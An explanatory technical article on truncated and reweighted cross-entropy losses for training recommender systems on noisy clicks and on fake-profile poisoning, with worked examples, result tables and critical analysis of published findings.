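# Truncated and reweighted training losses against noisy and poisoned interactions in recommender systems

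## How a recommender learns from interactions, and how they can mislead it

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large catalogue, the items a person is most likely to want, such as films, news articles or restaurants. Most such systems learn from records of what people did before, and some of those records are unreliable. People click by accident or buy a book and regret it, and attackers run fake accounts to push a product up the rankings. Truncated loss and reweighted loss are two ways of training a recommender on records like these. Truncated loss discards the records on which the model's error is largest, while reweighted loss keeps them but reduces their influence. Neither needs extra information about the user or the item, so both are easy to add to an existing system. Whether they help depends on how often the records with large errors are also unreliable.

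### The interaction matrix and the predicted score

An interaction is a recorded event that links a user to an item, such as a click, a purchase or a rating. Ratings are explicit feedback because the user states an opinion. Clicks and purchases are implicit feedback. Platforms log them automatically and so have far more of them than ratings, but the user has not said whether the item was good.

Implicit feedback is usually stored as a matrix with one row per user and one column per item. The entry y(u,i) is 1 if user u has interacted with item i, and 0 otherwise. Almost all entries are 0. A much-used dataset from the review site Yelp has 45,548 users, 57,396 items and 1,672,520 interactions, so only about one entry in 1,560 is 1. He, Nie and colleagues noted in *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) that a 1 does not mean that the user likes the item, and a 0 may only mean that the user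 has never come across it.

From this matrix, a model learns to predict a score, ŷ(u,i), for every user-item pair. In matrix factorisation, the classic method, each user and each item has a short vector of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the inner product of the two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). The system then ranks the items that the user has not yet interacted with and recommends those with the highest scores.

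The model learns these vectors entirely from who interacted with what, using no information about the film or the restaurant itself. This approach is called collaborative filtering. Users with similar histories end up with similar vectors, so each gets recommendations from the other's history. A misleading interaction can therefore harm recommendations for other users too, because it changes the item's vector and so its score for them.

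### Sampled negatives and the two common losses

Training adjusts the vectors and other parameters to minimize a loss, a number measuring how wrong the predictions are. Implicit feedback poses a problem because it contains only positive examples. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) describes what happens if training treats every empty cell as a "no". The items the system should recommend later are all among those cells, so a model flexible enough to fit the matrix exactly would score them all 0 and could not rank them. Models trained this way work in practice only because of measures against overfitting.

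A common compromise is to draw a few empty cells at random and use them as negatives. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the truncated and reweighted losses for recommenders, uses one sampled negative for each observed interaction. Some of these negatives are items the user would have liked.

The first common loss is binary cross-entropy. For one user-item pair it is

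L(u,i) = −[ y(u,i) · log ŷ(u,i) + (1 − y(u,i)) · log(1 − ŷ(u,i)) ]

with ŷ between 0 and 1 and natural logarithms. For an observed interaction y is 1, the second term vanishes, and the loss is just −log ŷ. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. So "this interaction has a large loss" means the same as "the model gives this pair a low score although the user did interact with the item".

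The second is the BPR loss, short for Bayesian personalised ranking, which Rendle and colleagues proposed as a way around the problem of the empty cells. It compares two items for the same user: i, which the user interacted with, and j, which the user did not. Written as a quantity to minimise, as in *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021), it is the average over such triples of

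−log σ( ŷ(u,i) − ŷ(u,j) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

plus, in the original, a penalty on large parameter values. Only the gap between the scores counts, and the scores can be any real numbers. If item i leads by 2 points the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2 points the loss is 2.13. Under BPR, then, an interaction has no single loss of its own. It can fit well against one sampled negative and badly against the next. Under cross-entropy each interaction has one loss at any given moment of training, which makes it the simpler setting for dropping or down-weighting, and it is the one in which Wang, Feng and their co-authors worked out both of their methods.

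Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), gives every interaction equal weight in the average loss. It is the baseline in nearly all the experiments that follow.

### Four models and two measures of accuracy

The same four models keep turning up in those experiments:

- GMF (generalised matrix factorisation) multiplies the user's and the item's vectors entry by entry, as matrix factorisation does, but learns a separate weight for each entry and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
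- NeuMF (neural matrix factorisation) combines GMF with a multilayer neural network that takes the same user and item as input.
- CDAE (collaborative denoising auto-encoder) randomly corrupts a user's list of interactions and trains a neural network to reconstruct the original list.
- LightGCN, from He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, treats the data as a graph joining users to items, repeatedly computes each vector from the vectors of its neighbours, and scores a pair by the inner product of the combined results.

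To test a model, researchers hide some of each user's interactions, train on the rest, and check where the model ranks the hidden items. Recall@K is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top K. NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also accounts for position. It adds 1/log₂(r + 1) for each hidden item at rank r in the top K, then divides the sum by the highest sum possible for that user.

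Suppose a user has four hidden items and the model's top five contains two of them, at ranks 1 and 4. Recall@5 is 2/4 = 0.5. For NDCG@5, the hits score 1 and 0.43, a total of 1.43. A perfect list would have hits at ranks 1 to 4 and score 2.56, so NDCG@5 is 1.43/2.56 = 0.56. If the two hits were at ranks 4 and 5, Recall@5 would still be 0.5, but NDCG@5 would fall to 0.32. Reported figures are averages over all test users and are small on large catalogues. For example, a Recall@50 of 0.08 on Yelp is normal.

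### Noisy interactions and poisoned interactions

A noisy interaction, or false positive, comes from a real user but does not reflect liking. Wang, Feng and their co-authors define it as a user-item pair for which the interaction matrix holds a 1 although the user does not like the item. Users may click by mistake, because an item is at the top of the page, or because a headline misleads them. Purchases can be noisy too, since many end in bad reviews or returns. The problem can be severe for news, where their paper cites earlier research in which more than half of the clicks did not reflect the user's preferences.

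Interaction data also contains false negatives, empty cells that do not mean disinterest, often because the platform never showed the user the item (*From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback*, 2025). Methods that judge observed interactions mostly do not address them. Positives are scarce in a matrix that is more than 99% empty, so a false positive probably does more harm than a false negative.

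A poisoned interaction is one that an attacker plants to change what the system recommends. The attacker registers accounts and gives each a made-up history, or fake profile. Injecting these profiles is called a shilling attack. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a software library for comparing attacks and defences, describes the usual goal as increasing a chosen target item's exposure among all users. Each fake profile contains the target and other items that make the account look normal and tie it to real users.

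Attacks differ mainly in how they choose those other items. Random profiles use items picked at random. Bandwagon profiles use popular items, which many real users also have in their histories. For optimisation-based profiles, the attacker searches for the fake interactions that would promote the target most after a recommender trains on them, often using a substitute model because the real one is inaccessible.

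Noisy and poisoned interactions both appear in the matrix as a 1, but they differ in origin and coordination. A person who mis-clicks has real tastes, which show in the rest of their history, whereas every interaction in a fake profile serves the attack. Accidental clicks are mostly scattered, although a misleading headline can draw thousands of people to the same article. Fake profiles are designed to share the same few targets, so their interactions reinforce one another in a way that stray clicks seldom do. This strongly affects how easily a model fits them.

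Attacks also differ from noise in having an aim. Noise makes recommendations somewhat worse across the board, while an attack can succeed with little change in average accuracy. In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained matrix factorisation on a Yelp dataset with and without fake profiles. The hit ratio in the top 20, an accuracy measure similar to recall, was 3.76% on the clean data and between 3.73% and 3.87% across four attacks, so this measure alone would not have revealed the attacks.

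Attack studies therefore use a separate measure, the target hit ratio (T-HR@50). For each target item, it is the share of real users who have not already interacted with the item and now find it in their top 50 recommendations. These shares are then averaged over the target items. If 40 of 1,000 real users already bought a target and 24 of the other 960 now see it in their top 50, its ratio is 24/960, or 2.5%. Lower is better for the defender. In Zhang and colleagues' main tests, the targets were obscure items that started at zero, and the highest figure for an undefended model on the Yelp data was 1.76%. On a site with 31,668 users, even that small percentage puts each target in front of about 550 people, on average, who would otherwise not have seen it.

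### How researchers label noise

Nobody can look inside a user's head, so experiments on natural noise need a stand-in for "did not like it". The stand-in is some later behaviour that happens to be on record. The four datasets that recur in this literature use these rules:

| Dataset | Interaction | Counted as noisy | Interactions | Noisy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa | click on a news article | reading time under 10 seconds | 419,491 | 59–61% |
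| Amazon-book | purchase of a book | rating below 3 out of 5 | 2,714,021 | 7% |
| Yelp | review of a restaurant or bar | rating below 3 out of 5 | 1,672,520 | 16% |
| MovieLens-100k | rating of a film | rating below 3 out of 5 | 79,619 | 16% |

The first three rows follow the 2020 denoising paper. The MovieLens row and the higher Adressa figure come from *Are We Really Making Recommendations Robust?* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, 2025), which re-tests six denoising methods.

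The rules for labelling interactions as noise are conventions, and they vary between papers. For MovieLens, the same three researchers later used a much stricter rule in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, 2026), which counts any rating below 5 as noise, including the four-star ratings that their earlier paper treated as genuine preferences. *Learning Robust Recommenders through Cross-Model Agreement* (2021) also built clean test sets from five-star ratings alone. The ten-second rule can mislabel clicks on short news items, which a reader can take in in less time than that. The 2020 paper assumes that noisy interactions are a minority, because otherwise the data would be unfit for training a recommender, but by its own rule they make up 59% of Adressa.

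The standard set-up splits the interactions 8:1:1 into training, validation and test data. Researchers delete the interactions labelled noisy from the test set only, so that the test measures whether the model recommends things people like rather than whether it predicts mis-clicks. They leave the noise in the training data because real platforms often can't identify it. Most users leave no rating after a purchase, and many products have no reading time to measure. Researchers use the labels only for evaluation. This was still the usual protocol in 2026, and *Learning Robust Recommenders from Noisy Implicit Feedback via GMM-Weighted Bayesian Transition Matrix* (2026) follows it. Under this protocol, the validation data, which researchers use to decide when to stop training, are noisier than the test data.

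In 2020 Wang and colleagues used these labels to measure how much noise hurts a recommender. They trained NeuMF once on all interactions and once with the noisy ones removed, then tested both versions on the clean test set. Noise lowered Recall@20 from 0.4040 to 0.3081 on Adressa, a drop of 24%, and from 0.0293 to 0.0265 on Amazon-book, a drop of about 10%. The cleaned version did better despite having fewer training interactions, less than half as many on Adressa. Some of the gap may come from the test, because the same rule cleaned both the training and the test data, and a model trained only on long reads has an advantage at predicting long reads. Still, the comparison gives a rough idea of how much a perfect filter could improve recall.

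### Reliability

What a filter would need to know is the reliability of each interaction: the probability that it is genuine, given that it was observed and given the user and the item. In symbols,

reliability(u,i) = P( Y*(u,i) = 1 | Y(u,i) = 1, u, i )

where Y is the recorded entry and Y* is the true preference, 1 if the user really likes the item. For a poisoned interaction there is no true preference to speak of, and the sensible convention is to set its reliability to 0. If one knew this number for every interaction, one could multiply each loss by it, and Zeng and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that the expected training loss should then come close to the loss on clean data.

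Y* never appears in an ordinary log, and the 2026 paper points out that reliability cannot be worked out from the log alone, however large it grows. Suppose 10% of a certain group of users click on a certain kind of article. Perhaps 10% like such articles and nobody clicks by mistake, or perhaps only 5% like them and another 5% were misled by the headline. Both cases produce the same matrix, and more clicks of the same sort will not distinguish them. Any method that works from interactions alone therefore has to assume something about what unreliable ones look like. Truncated and reweighted losses assume that the model fits them badly.

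## Truncated loss: dropping the interactions that fit worst

Statisticians were discarding badly fitting data points long before recommender systems existed. The standard way to fit a model to numbers such as star ratings is least squares, which chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of squared residuals. A residual is the gap between the recorded value and the model's prediction. Because residuals are squared, a rating that the model misses by 4 stars adds 16 to the sum, as much as sixteen ratings missed by 1 star, so a few outliers can pull the whole fit towards them.

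Least trimmed squares fits a model to only h of the n data points, where the analyst chooses h in advance. It looks for the parameters that minimise the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, and the other n − h points have no effect. Suppose five people rate a film 4, 4, 5, 4 and 1, and the model is a single number. Least squares gives the mean, 3.6, which is lower than four of the five ratings. With h = 4, least trimmed squares drops the 1 and gives 4.25.

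Which points have the smallest residuals depends on the fit, and the fit depends on which points remain. Software therefore usually alternates between fitting the model and dropping the points with the largest residuals, stopping when the dropped set no longer changes. No round can raise the trimmed sum, so the process converges, though not always to the best solution. If outliers distort the first fit enough to have small residuals, the procedure keeps them and drops clean points instead.

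### Trimming against fake ratings

Cheng and Hurley (2010) brought trimming to recommenders in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization*, to defend against attacks. Matrix factorisation on ratings usually minimises squared error, which makes it sensitive to outliers, so an attacker can exploit it by planting extreme ratings. Cheng and Hurley compared their trimmed version with ordinary least squares and with an M-estimator, which keeps every rating but penalises large residuals less heavily than squared error does. Trimming was the most robust of the three, and it was more accurate than earlier robust recommenders.

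*Recommender Systems Robust to Data Poisoning using Trim Learning* (Hidano and Kiyomoto, 2020) trims whole accounts instead of single ratings. It uses trim learning, which Jagielski and colleagues devised in 2018 to protect linear regression from poisoned data. Given N honest samples and some malicious ones, trim learning searches for the N samples and the fitted model that together give the smallest loss. Hidano and Kiyomoto argued that attackers find it hard to imitate real users, so fake accounts should have a larger training loss. They also expected the items that fake accounts rate to fit worse for all users, so their method trims items too.

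The algorithm first fits a matrix factorisation model to the users and items it currently keeps. It then computes vectors for the trimmed users and items while holding the kept ones fixed, so that every user and item has a loss and trimmed ones can return. Next it selects the users and items that give the smallest total loss as the new set to keep, and it repeats these steps until the set stops changing.

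The tests used MovieLens 1M, a million film ratings from about 6,000 people. Each fake account gave the top rating to a randomly chosen target film and also rated some filler films to look normal. In random attacks, the fake accounts rated the fillers near the overall average, and in average attacks they rated each filler near that film's own average. In bandwagon attacks, half of the fillers were the most popular films, and the fake accounts gave these the top rating. In obfuscated attacks, all the fillers came from the highly popular films, and the fake accounts rated them near the overall average. The table gives the share of fake accounts that the method trimmed when there was one fake account for every ten real ones, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows results for an older detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find accounts that resemble one another too closely.

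| Attack | Fillers: 5% of films | Fillers: 10% | Fillers: 20% | PCA detector, fillers: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76% | 94% | 100% | 1% |
| Average | 76% | 94% | 100% | 75% |
| Bandwagon | 32% | 86% | 99% | 77% |
| Obfuscated | 33% | 92% | 100% | 11% |

These detection rates are high partly because Hidano and Kiyomoto set the algorithm to keep exactly as many users as there were real ones, and to trim exactly as many items as there were fillers plus the target. The operator of a real platform would know neither number. Because the method trims as many accounts as there are fakes, it removes one real user for every fake it misses. At 32% detection, 68% of the trimmed accounts belong to real people.

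Profile length probably also affected detection. An account's loss is a sum over its ratings, so a long profile collects more loss than a short one with the same average error. Real users in MovieLens 1M have rated about 166 films on average. With fillers at 5%, a fake account has rated roughly 190 films, close to that average, and detection of the bandwagon attack falls to 32%. At 20%, it has rated around 750 films, far more than most real users.

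Hidano and Kiyomoto did not report recommendation quality after trimming or how far the target film rose. Their algorithm returns vectors only for the users and items it keeps, so with fillers at 10%, the model leaves out a tenth of the films.

### From ratings to clicks

A rating can be wrong in its value, as when a fake account gives five stars to a film that everyone else gives two. In implicit feedback every recorded interaction is a 1, so the only way for one to fit badly is for the model to score it low. Wang and colleagues applied trimming to this kind of data in a paper that they posted in June 2020 and published at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, in 2021. Their truncated cross-entropy loss, T-CE, is

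L_T-CE(u,i) = 0, if y(u,i) = 1 and L(u,i) > τ

L_T-CE(u,i) = L(u,i), otherwise

where L is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and τ is a threshold. For an observed interaction L is −log ŷ, so a loss above τ means the same as a score below e^(−τ). A threshold of 1.6, for example, removes every observed interaction that the model scores below about 0.2. In effect T-CE makes a crude guess at each interaction's reliability, 1 if the model fits it tolerably and 0 if not.

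The condition y(u,i) = 1 limits truncation to observed interactions. A sampled negative can also have a large loss if the model gives a high score to an item the user never interacted with, and some of these pairs are surely false negatives. Wang and colleagues did not truncate their losses because they judged false positives to be more harmful in such sparse data.

A dropped positive has no influence on the training step in which it is dropped. It is not sampled as a negative either, because the matrix still holds a 1 for it and negatives are drawn only from empty cells. All the negatives in the batch still count, so at a drop rate of 30% the model trains on ten negatives for every seven positives, which probably lowers all its scores a little.

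### A drop rate that starts at zero

A fixed threshold is easy to implement but works badly, because losses shrink as training goes on. A value of τ that cuts off the worst tenth of the positives early in training may cut off almost none of them later. Losses also vary from one dataset to another. Wang and colleagues therefore fix the drop rate, the share of positives to discard, and let the threshold follow from it. Once the positives in a batch are in order of loss, any given drop rate corresponds to one cut-off point. The drop rate itself depends on the training step T:

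ε(T) = min(α·T, ε_max)

It starts at zero, climbs in a straight line with slope α, and stays at ε_max once it gets there.

The drop rate starts at zero because an untrained model has random parameters and scores interactions near 0.5, so every positive has a loss near 0.69 and the order of the losses is close to chance. Dropping the tenth with the highest losses at this stage would discard genuine and noisy interactions alike. A large loss becomes informative only after the model has trained on all the data for a while, so the rate rises slowly, and the filter tightens as the model gets better at telling the two apart. The cap ε_max limits how much data is lost. The rise can't be too slow, though, because a recommender with enough capacity eventually fits the noisy interactions about as well as the genuine ones, and the losses no longer separate them.

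Wang and colleagues increased the drop rate linearly, rather than along a polynomial or logarithmic curve, because a more complex curve would have needed more settings to tune. In practice they set α indirectly, by choosing the number of steps the drop rate takes to reach its maximum, and α is the maximum divided by that number. The example command published with their code, for GMF on Yelp, uses a maximum of 0.1 and 30,000 steps, so the drop rate is 1% at step 3,000, 5% at step 15,000 and 10% from step 30,000 on. With batches of 1,024, reaching the maximum takes either 11 or 23 passes through the Yelp training data, depending on whether the 1,024 includes the sampled negatives.

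One training step goes like this:

1. Take the next batch of observed interactions from the shuffled training data.
2. For the users in the batch, draw an equal number of empty cells at random as negatives.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss of every pair with the model's current parameters.
4. Sort the observed interactions by loss and set aside the share ε(T) with the largest losses.
5. Average the loss over all the remaining pairs, negatives included, and adjust the parameters by one step to lower that average.
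6. Update the drop rate for the next step.

Truncation adds almost no computing time, since training computes the losses anyway. An interaction dropped in one pass can return in the next, when it is compared with different interactions. In practice, though, dropped interactions tend to stay dropped, because little in training raises their scores, while the scores of the interactions the model does train on keep rising. When Wang and colleagues trained GMF on Amazon-book with T-CE, the losses of the noisy interactions became extremely large, while the loss over all training interactions stayed small and stable. This is the desired result for noise, but a genuine interaction dropped early can also keep being dropped.

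### One batch worked through

Take a batch with ten observed interactions. The table lists the model's score for each and the loss that follows from it. The third column, 1 − ŷ, is the strength with which the interaction pushes its own score up in the next training step. (This holds for models such as GMF that squeeze a raw score into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function. The push acts on the raw score.)

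| Score ŷ | Loss −log ŷ | Push 1 − ŷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The losses add up to 7.62. At a drop rate of 20%, T-CE discards the two interactions with scores of 0.2 and 0.05, which any loss threshold between 0.92 and 1.61 would separate from the rest. Their combined loss is 4.61, so dropping a fifth of the positives removes 60% of the total loss. Their share of the influence on the model is smaller, at 1.75 of the 4.05 that the pushes sum to, or 43%, but still more than twice their share of the batch.

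The calculation is the same whether the two dropped interactions are mis-clicks or the only two records of a user's new interest in gardening. Dropping mis-clicks removes the worst influence in the batch, but dropping the gardening records removes what the model most needed to learn.

### What Wang and colleagues found

Their 2020 version tested T-CE with GMF, NeuMF and CDAE on Adressa, Amazon-book and Yelp, with noisy training data and clean test data. Without T-CE, noise lowered NeuMF's Recall@20 on Adressa by nearly a quarter. Averaged over Recall and NDCG at two list lengths on each of the three datasets, T-CE improved on ordinary training by 8.10% for GMF, 12.98% for NeuMF and 5.36% for CDAE. In most cases it also did better than their reweighted loss, which keeps the badly fitting interactions at a lower weight.

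| Model | Training | Adressa, Recall@20 | Amazon-book, Recall@50 | Yelp, Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | ordinary | 0.2141 | 0.0610 | 0.0830 |
| GMF | T-CE | 0.2210 (+3.2%) | 0.0707 (+15.9%) | 0.0871 (+4.9%) |
| NeuMF | ordinary | 0.3081 | 0.0509 | 0.0771 |
| NeuMF | T-CE | 0.3158 (+2.5%) | 0.0600 (+17.9%) | 0.0800 (+3.8%) |
| CDAE | ordinary | 0.3208 | 0.0989 | 0.1112 |
| CDAE | T-CE | 0.3220 (+0.4%) | 0.1088 (+10.0%) | 0.1165 (+4.8%) |

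All thirty-six comparisons favour T-CE, but the gains vary widely. NeuMF's average gain of 12.98% owes much to very short lists on Adressa, where Recall@3 rose by 29% and NDCG@3 by 34%. For GMF and CDAE, the gains were largest on Amazon-book and smallest on Adressa. NeuMF's gains with T-CE instead averaged 18.6% on Adressa, 16.9% on Amazon-book and 3.4% on Yelp. Wang and colleagues report the first pattern without excepting NeuMF, and attribute it to Adressa's small size and its 59% noise.

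For NeuMF on Adressa, Recall@20 was 0.3081 with ordinary training, 0.3158 with T-CE and 0.4040 with the noise removed, as a perfect filter would do. T-CE therefore closed only 8% of the gap. NDCG@20 was 0.1732, 0.1885 and 0.1963 respectively, so T-CE closed 66% of that gap. It moved relevant articles up the list much more than it brought additional ones into the top 20.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of loss. On Amazon-book, NeuMF with T-CE scored slightly below GMF with ordinary training, and CDAE with ordinary training scored far above both. Wang and colleagues attribute NeuMF's large gain from T-CE to its extra neural network layers, which let it fit more of the noise. That may be right, but a model that overfits tends to improve with almost any regularization.

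"Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation" split test users into four groups by number of interactions, because discarding data might hurt users with short histories most. It then compared NDCG@100 for GMF with and without T-CE on Amazon-book and Yelp. T-CE helped in every group, including the least active users. The paper did not group items by number of interactions, so its results don't show how T-CE affects items with few of them.

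T-CE needs careful tuning of two settings that ordinary training doesn't have, the maximum drop rate and the number of steps taken to reach it. Wang and colleagues tried fifty combinations, with ten maximum rates from 0.05 to 0.5 and five step counts from 1,000 to 30,000. For GMF on Amazon-book and Yelp, the best maximum rate was between 0.1 and 0.3, and accuracy fell sharply above 0.4 because too much data was dropped. How quickly the drop rate rose also mattered, particularly on Amazon-book, where accuracy was still improving at the slowest setting they tried. The paper reports a single figure for each case, with no spread over repeated runs, so a gain as small as CDAE's 0.4% on Adressa could be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues have since re-tested the method.

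### How many of the discarded interactions were noise?

The researchers used the noise labels to check whether the interactions T-CE discarded were noisy. For GMF on Amazon-book, once the drop rate had levelled off, T-CE was discarding nearly half of the noisy interactions. However, only about 10% of the interactions it discarded were noisy (its precision), and the rest were purchases that the buyer had rated 3 or higher.

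Much of this follows from arithmetic. Let N be the number of observed interactions, p the noise rate, ε the drop rate and r the share of the noise that the filter catches. There are pN noisy interactions, so the filter discards r·p·N of them, out of εN discarded interactions in all. Dividing the one by the other gives

precision = r · p / ε

Because r cannot exceed 1, precision cannot exceed p/ε. If the drop rate is higher than the noise rate, even a perfect filter drops some genuine interactions. A drop rate below the noise rate allows 100% precision but leaves some noise in, since r can be at most ε/p.

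Amazon-book has 199,475 noisy interactions, so p is 7.35%. The table shows the formula's results for a filter that catches half of the noise, as T-CE nearly did, and for a perfect filter.

| Drop rate | Precision when the filter catches half the noise | Precision of a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36.7% | 73.5% |
| 0.20 | 18.4% | 36.7% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 29.4% |
| 0.30 | 12.2% | 24.5% |
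| 0.40 | 9.2% | 18.4% |

The paper's figures are not quite consistent. Wang and colleagues also say that T-CE's precision was about twice that of random dropping. Random dropping at rate ε catches a share ε of the noise with precision p, so T-CE's advantage over chance must be the same for recall and precision (r/ε = precision/p). If T-CE caught half of the noise and was twice as good as chance, the drop rate was 25% and the precision 14.7%. If it caught half of the noise with 10% precision, the drop rate was about 37%, outside the range that worked best, and T-CE was only 1.4 times as good as chance.

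The discrepancy may come from the baseline, which the paper defines as the noisy share of all training samples. But if these include the sampled negatives, chance precision falls to 3.7%, and 10% is 2.7 times that, which is not "about twice" either. These figures are all rounded descriptions of a curve, so some imprecision is normal. On any reading, between 85% and 90% of what T-CE discarded was genuine.

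In absolute numbers, T-CE seems to discard too many genuine interactions for the noise it removes. The Amazon-book training set has about 2.17 million interactions, of which 160,000 are noisy. At an assumed drop rate of 25%, T-CE discards some 543,000 interactions in each pass, 80,000 of them noisy and 463,000 genuine. This removes 23% of all the genuine interactions and lowers the noise rate from 7.35% to 4.9%.

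Yet T-CE raised accuracy on Amazon-book by more than the removal of noise can easily explain. Removing all the noise, as a perfect filter would, had raised NeuMF's Recall@20 there by 10.6% and its NDCG@20 by 9.7%. T-CE, with its many mistakes, raised NeuMF's Recall and NDCG there by 14% to 20%. The comparison is rough because the list lengths differ (20 for the full removal, 50 and 100 for T-CE), but if T-CE helped only by cleaning the data, it should not have beaten a perfect filter.

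Wang and colleagues conclude that removing noise is worth the loss of many clean samples. Part of the gain may instead come from dropping hard genuine interactions, which may keep the model from overfitting to rare cases. Measuring the accuracy of a model trained with the same share of positives dropped at random would help separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues used random dropping only as a baseline for how much noise T-CE caught, and did not report the recommendation accuracy of a model trained that way.

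## Reweighted loss: lowering the weight of doubtful interactions

Truncated loss either counts an interaction in full or discards it, and on Amazon-book at least 85% of the interactions that T-CE discarded were genuine. Reweighted loss keeps every interaction in training and lowers the weight of those the model fits badly, so each wrong guess does less damage. How much less depends on the interaction's influence, which is the change that it alone would cause in the model's parameters in one training step. Mathematically, this is the negative gradient of its loss with respect to the parameters.

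### M-estimators and a test on ratings

An M-estimator fits a model by minimising the sum of some function of the residuals. Least squares is one example, in which a rating's influence grows in proportion to its residual, without limit. Robust M-estimators use functions that grow more slowly. *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1964, reprinted 1992) introduced the best-known one, an intermediate between the mean and the median. It uses squared error for residuals up to a threshold and a straight line beyond it, so a rating's influence stops growing once its residual reaches the threshold.

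The five film ratings from before (4, 4, 5, 4 and 1) have a mean of 3.6 and a median of 4. Huber's method with a threshold of 1.5 stars gives 3.875, because the one-star rating has an influence of 1.5 instead of nearly 3. Some other M-estimators are "redescending", meaning that influence rises at first and then falls back towards zero as the residual grows, so an extreme value hardly counts.

In *Robust collaborative filtering*, Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007) added M-estimators to matrix factorisation and studied how stable its recommendations were under noise and planted profiles. They concluded that M-estimators added no significant stability, although their algorithm could give better recommendations than existing ones. Cheng and Hurley's later finding that trimming was more robust than an M-estimator is consistent with this.

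The rating scale may be part of the reason. A fake rating can only be a few stars off, so capping its influence changes little. Suppose 20 real users give a film 3 stars and five fake accounts give it 5. The mean is 3.4. Huber's method with a threshold of 1.5 gives 3.375, while trimming the five ratings with the largest errors gives 3. A threshold of 0.5 would lower Huber's estimate to 3.125, but it would also limit the influence of many ordinary disagreements between real people. Capped influences still add up, so an attacker can make up for the cap by registering more accounts.

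### The R-CE weight

Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the raw score of each observed click up with a gradient of magnitude 1 − ŷ, which can't exceed 1, so a Huber-style cap would add little. To weaken doubtful clicks further, the gradient has to shrink again when the fit is very bad, as in a redescending M-estimator.

The reweighted cross-entropy loss, R-CE, has this property. Wang and colleagues define it as

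L_R-CE(u,i) = ω(u,i) · L(u,i)

ω(u,i) = ŷ(u,i)^β, if y(u,i) = 1

ω(u,i) = (1 − ŷ(u,i))^β, if y(u,i) = 0

where L is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and β, which is zero or more, controls how fast the weight falls. At β = 0 every weight is 1 and R-CE is ordinary training. At β = 0.2, an observed interaction has a weight of 0.98 if its score is 0.9, 0.87 at a score of 0.5, 0.55 at 0.05 and 0.40 at 0.01. Since the loss of an observed interaction is −log ŷ, its weight is also e^(−βL). Each extra unit of loss multiplies the weight by the same factor, which is 0.82 at β = 0.2.

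Wang and colleagues computed the weight from the score rather than the loss because the score stays between 0 and 1, while the loss has no upper limit. R-CE also needs no schedule like T-CE's rising drop rate. Early in training, all scores are near 0.5 and all weights near 0.87, so the weights start to differ only when the model begins to distinguish between interactions.

In effect, ŷ^β stands in for the unknown reliability. It is a lenient guess, since a mis-click with a score of 0.05 keeps more than half its weight although its true reliability is 0. The weight also depends on nothing but the score, so a mis-click and a genuine purchase of an obscure novel count equally if the model scores them the same. (Later methods adjust the weight for popularity or use signals besides the loss.)

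The second line of the weight function applies to sampled negatives, which T-CE does not change. Wang and colleagues added it to keep the losses of positives and negatives in the same range, so that badly fitting negatives would not dominate training. At β = 0.2, a sampled negative with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.63. The lower weight helps if the user would have liked the item but never saw it, but hurts if the model has wrongly ranked the item near the top, because it weakens the correction from that negative. Wang and colleagues suggested that the weight might reduce the harm from false negatives but did not test this.

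### Why the weight has to stay constant

The weight depends on the score, and the score depends on the parameters, so in principle the gradient should include the effect of a parameter change on the weight. Wang and colleagues compute the weight from the current score but treat it as a constant when taking the gradient. They say that including the effect would mislead the optimisation.

A short calculation shows how. For an observed interaction, R-CE is −ŷ^β · log ŷ. If the weight may vary, the derivative with respect to ŷ is

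−ŷ^(β−1) · (1 + β · log ŷ)

This derivative is negative for high scores, so training raises them, as it should. But it changes sign at ŷ = e^(−1/β), and below that point a training step lowers the score of an item the user did interact with, because shrinking the weight reduces the loss. At β = 0.2 this affects only interactions with scores below 0.007, but the threshold rises to 0.14 at β = 0.5 and 0.37 at β = 1. If the weight is treated as a constant, the derivative is −ŷ^(β−1), which is always negative, so training raises the score of every observed interaction, though sometimes only weakly.

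### The loss that R-CE really minimises

With the weight held constant, training no longer follows the slope of −ŷ^β · log ŷ. For observed interactions it follows the slope of a different function, the one whose derivative is −ŷ^(β−1):

(1 − ŷ^β) / β

This is the generalised cross-entropy loss, which *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) had proposed for image classifiers two years earlier, with q in place of β. For sampled negatives, 1 − ŷ replaces ŷ. So R-CE amounts to ordinary gradient descent on generalised cross-entropy.

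As β approaches 0, the function approaches −log ŷ, the ordinary cross-entropy. At β = 1 it is 1 − ŷ, which is linear and equals half the mean absolute error. An observed interaction with a score of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61 under cross-entropy, 3.01 at β = 0.2 and 0.99 at β = 1. The loss never exceeds 1/β, which is 5 at β = 0.2.

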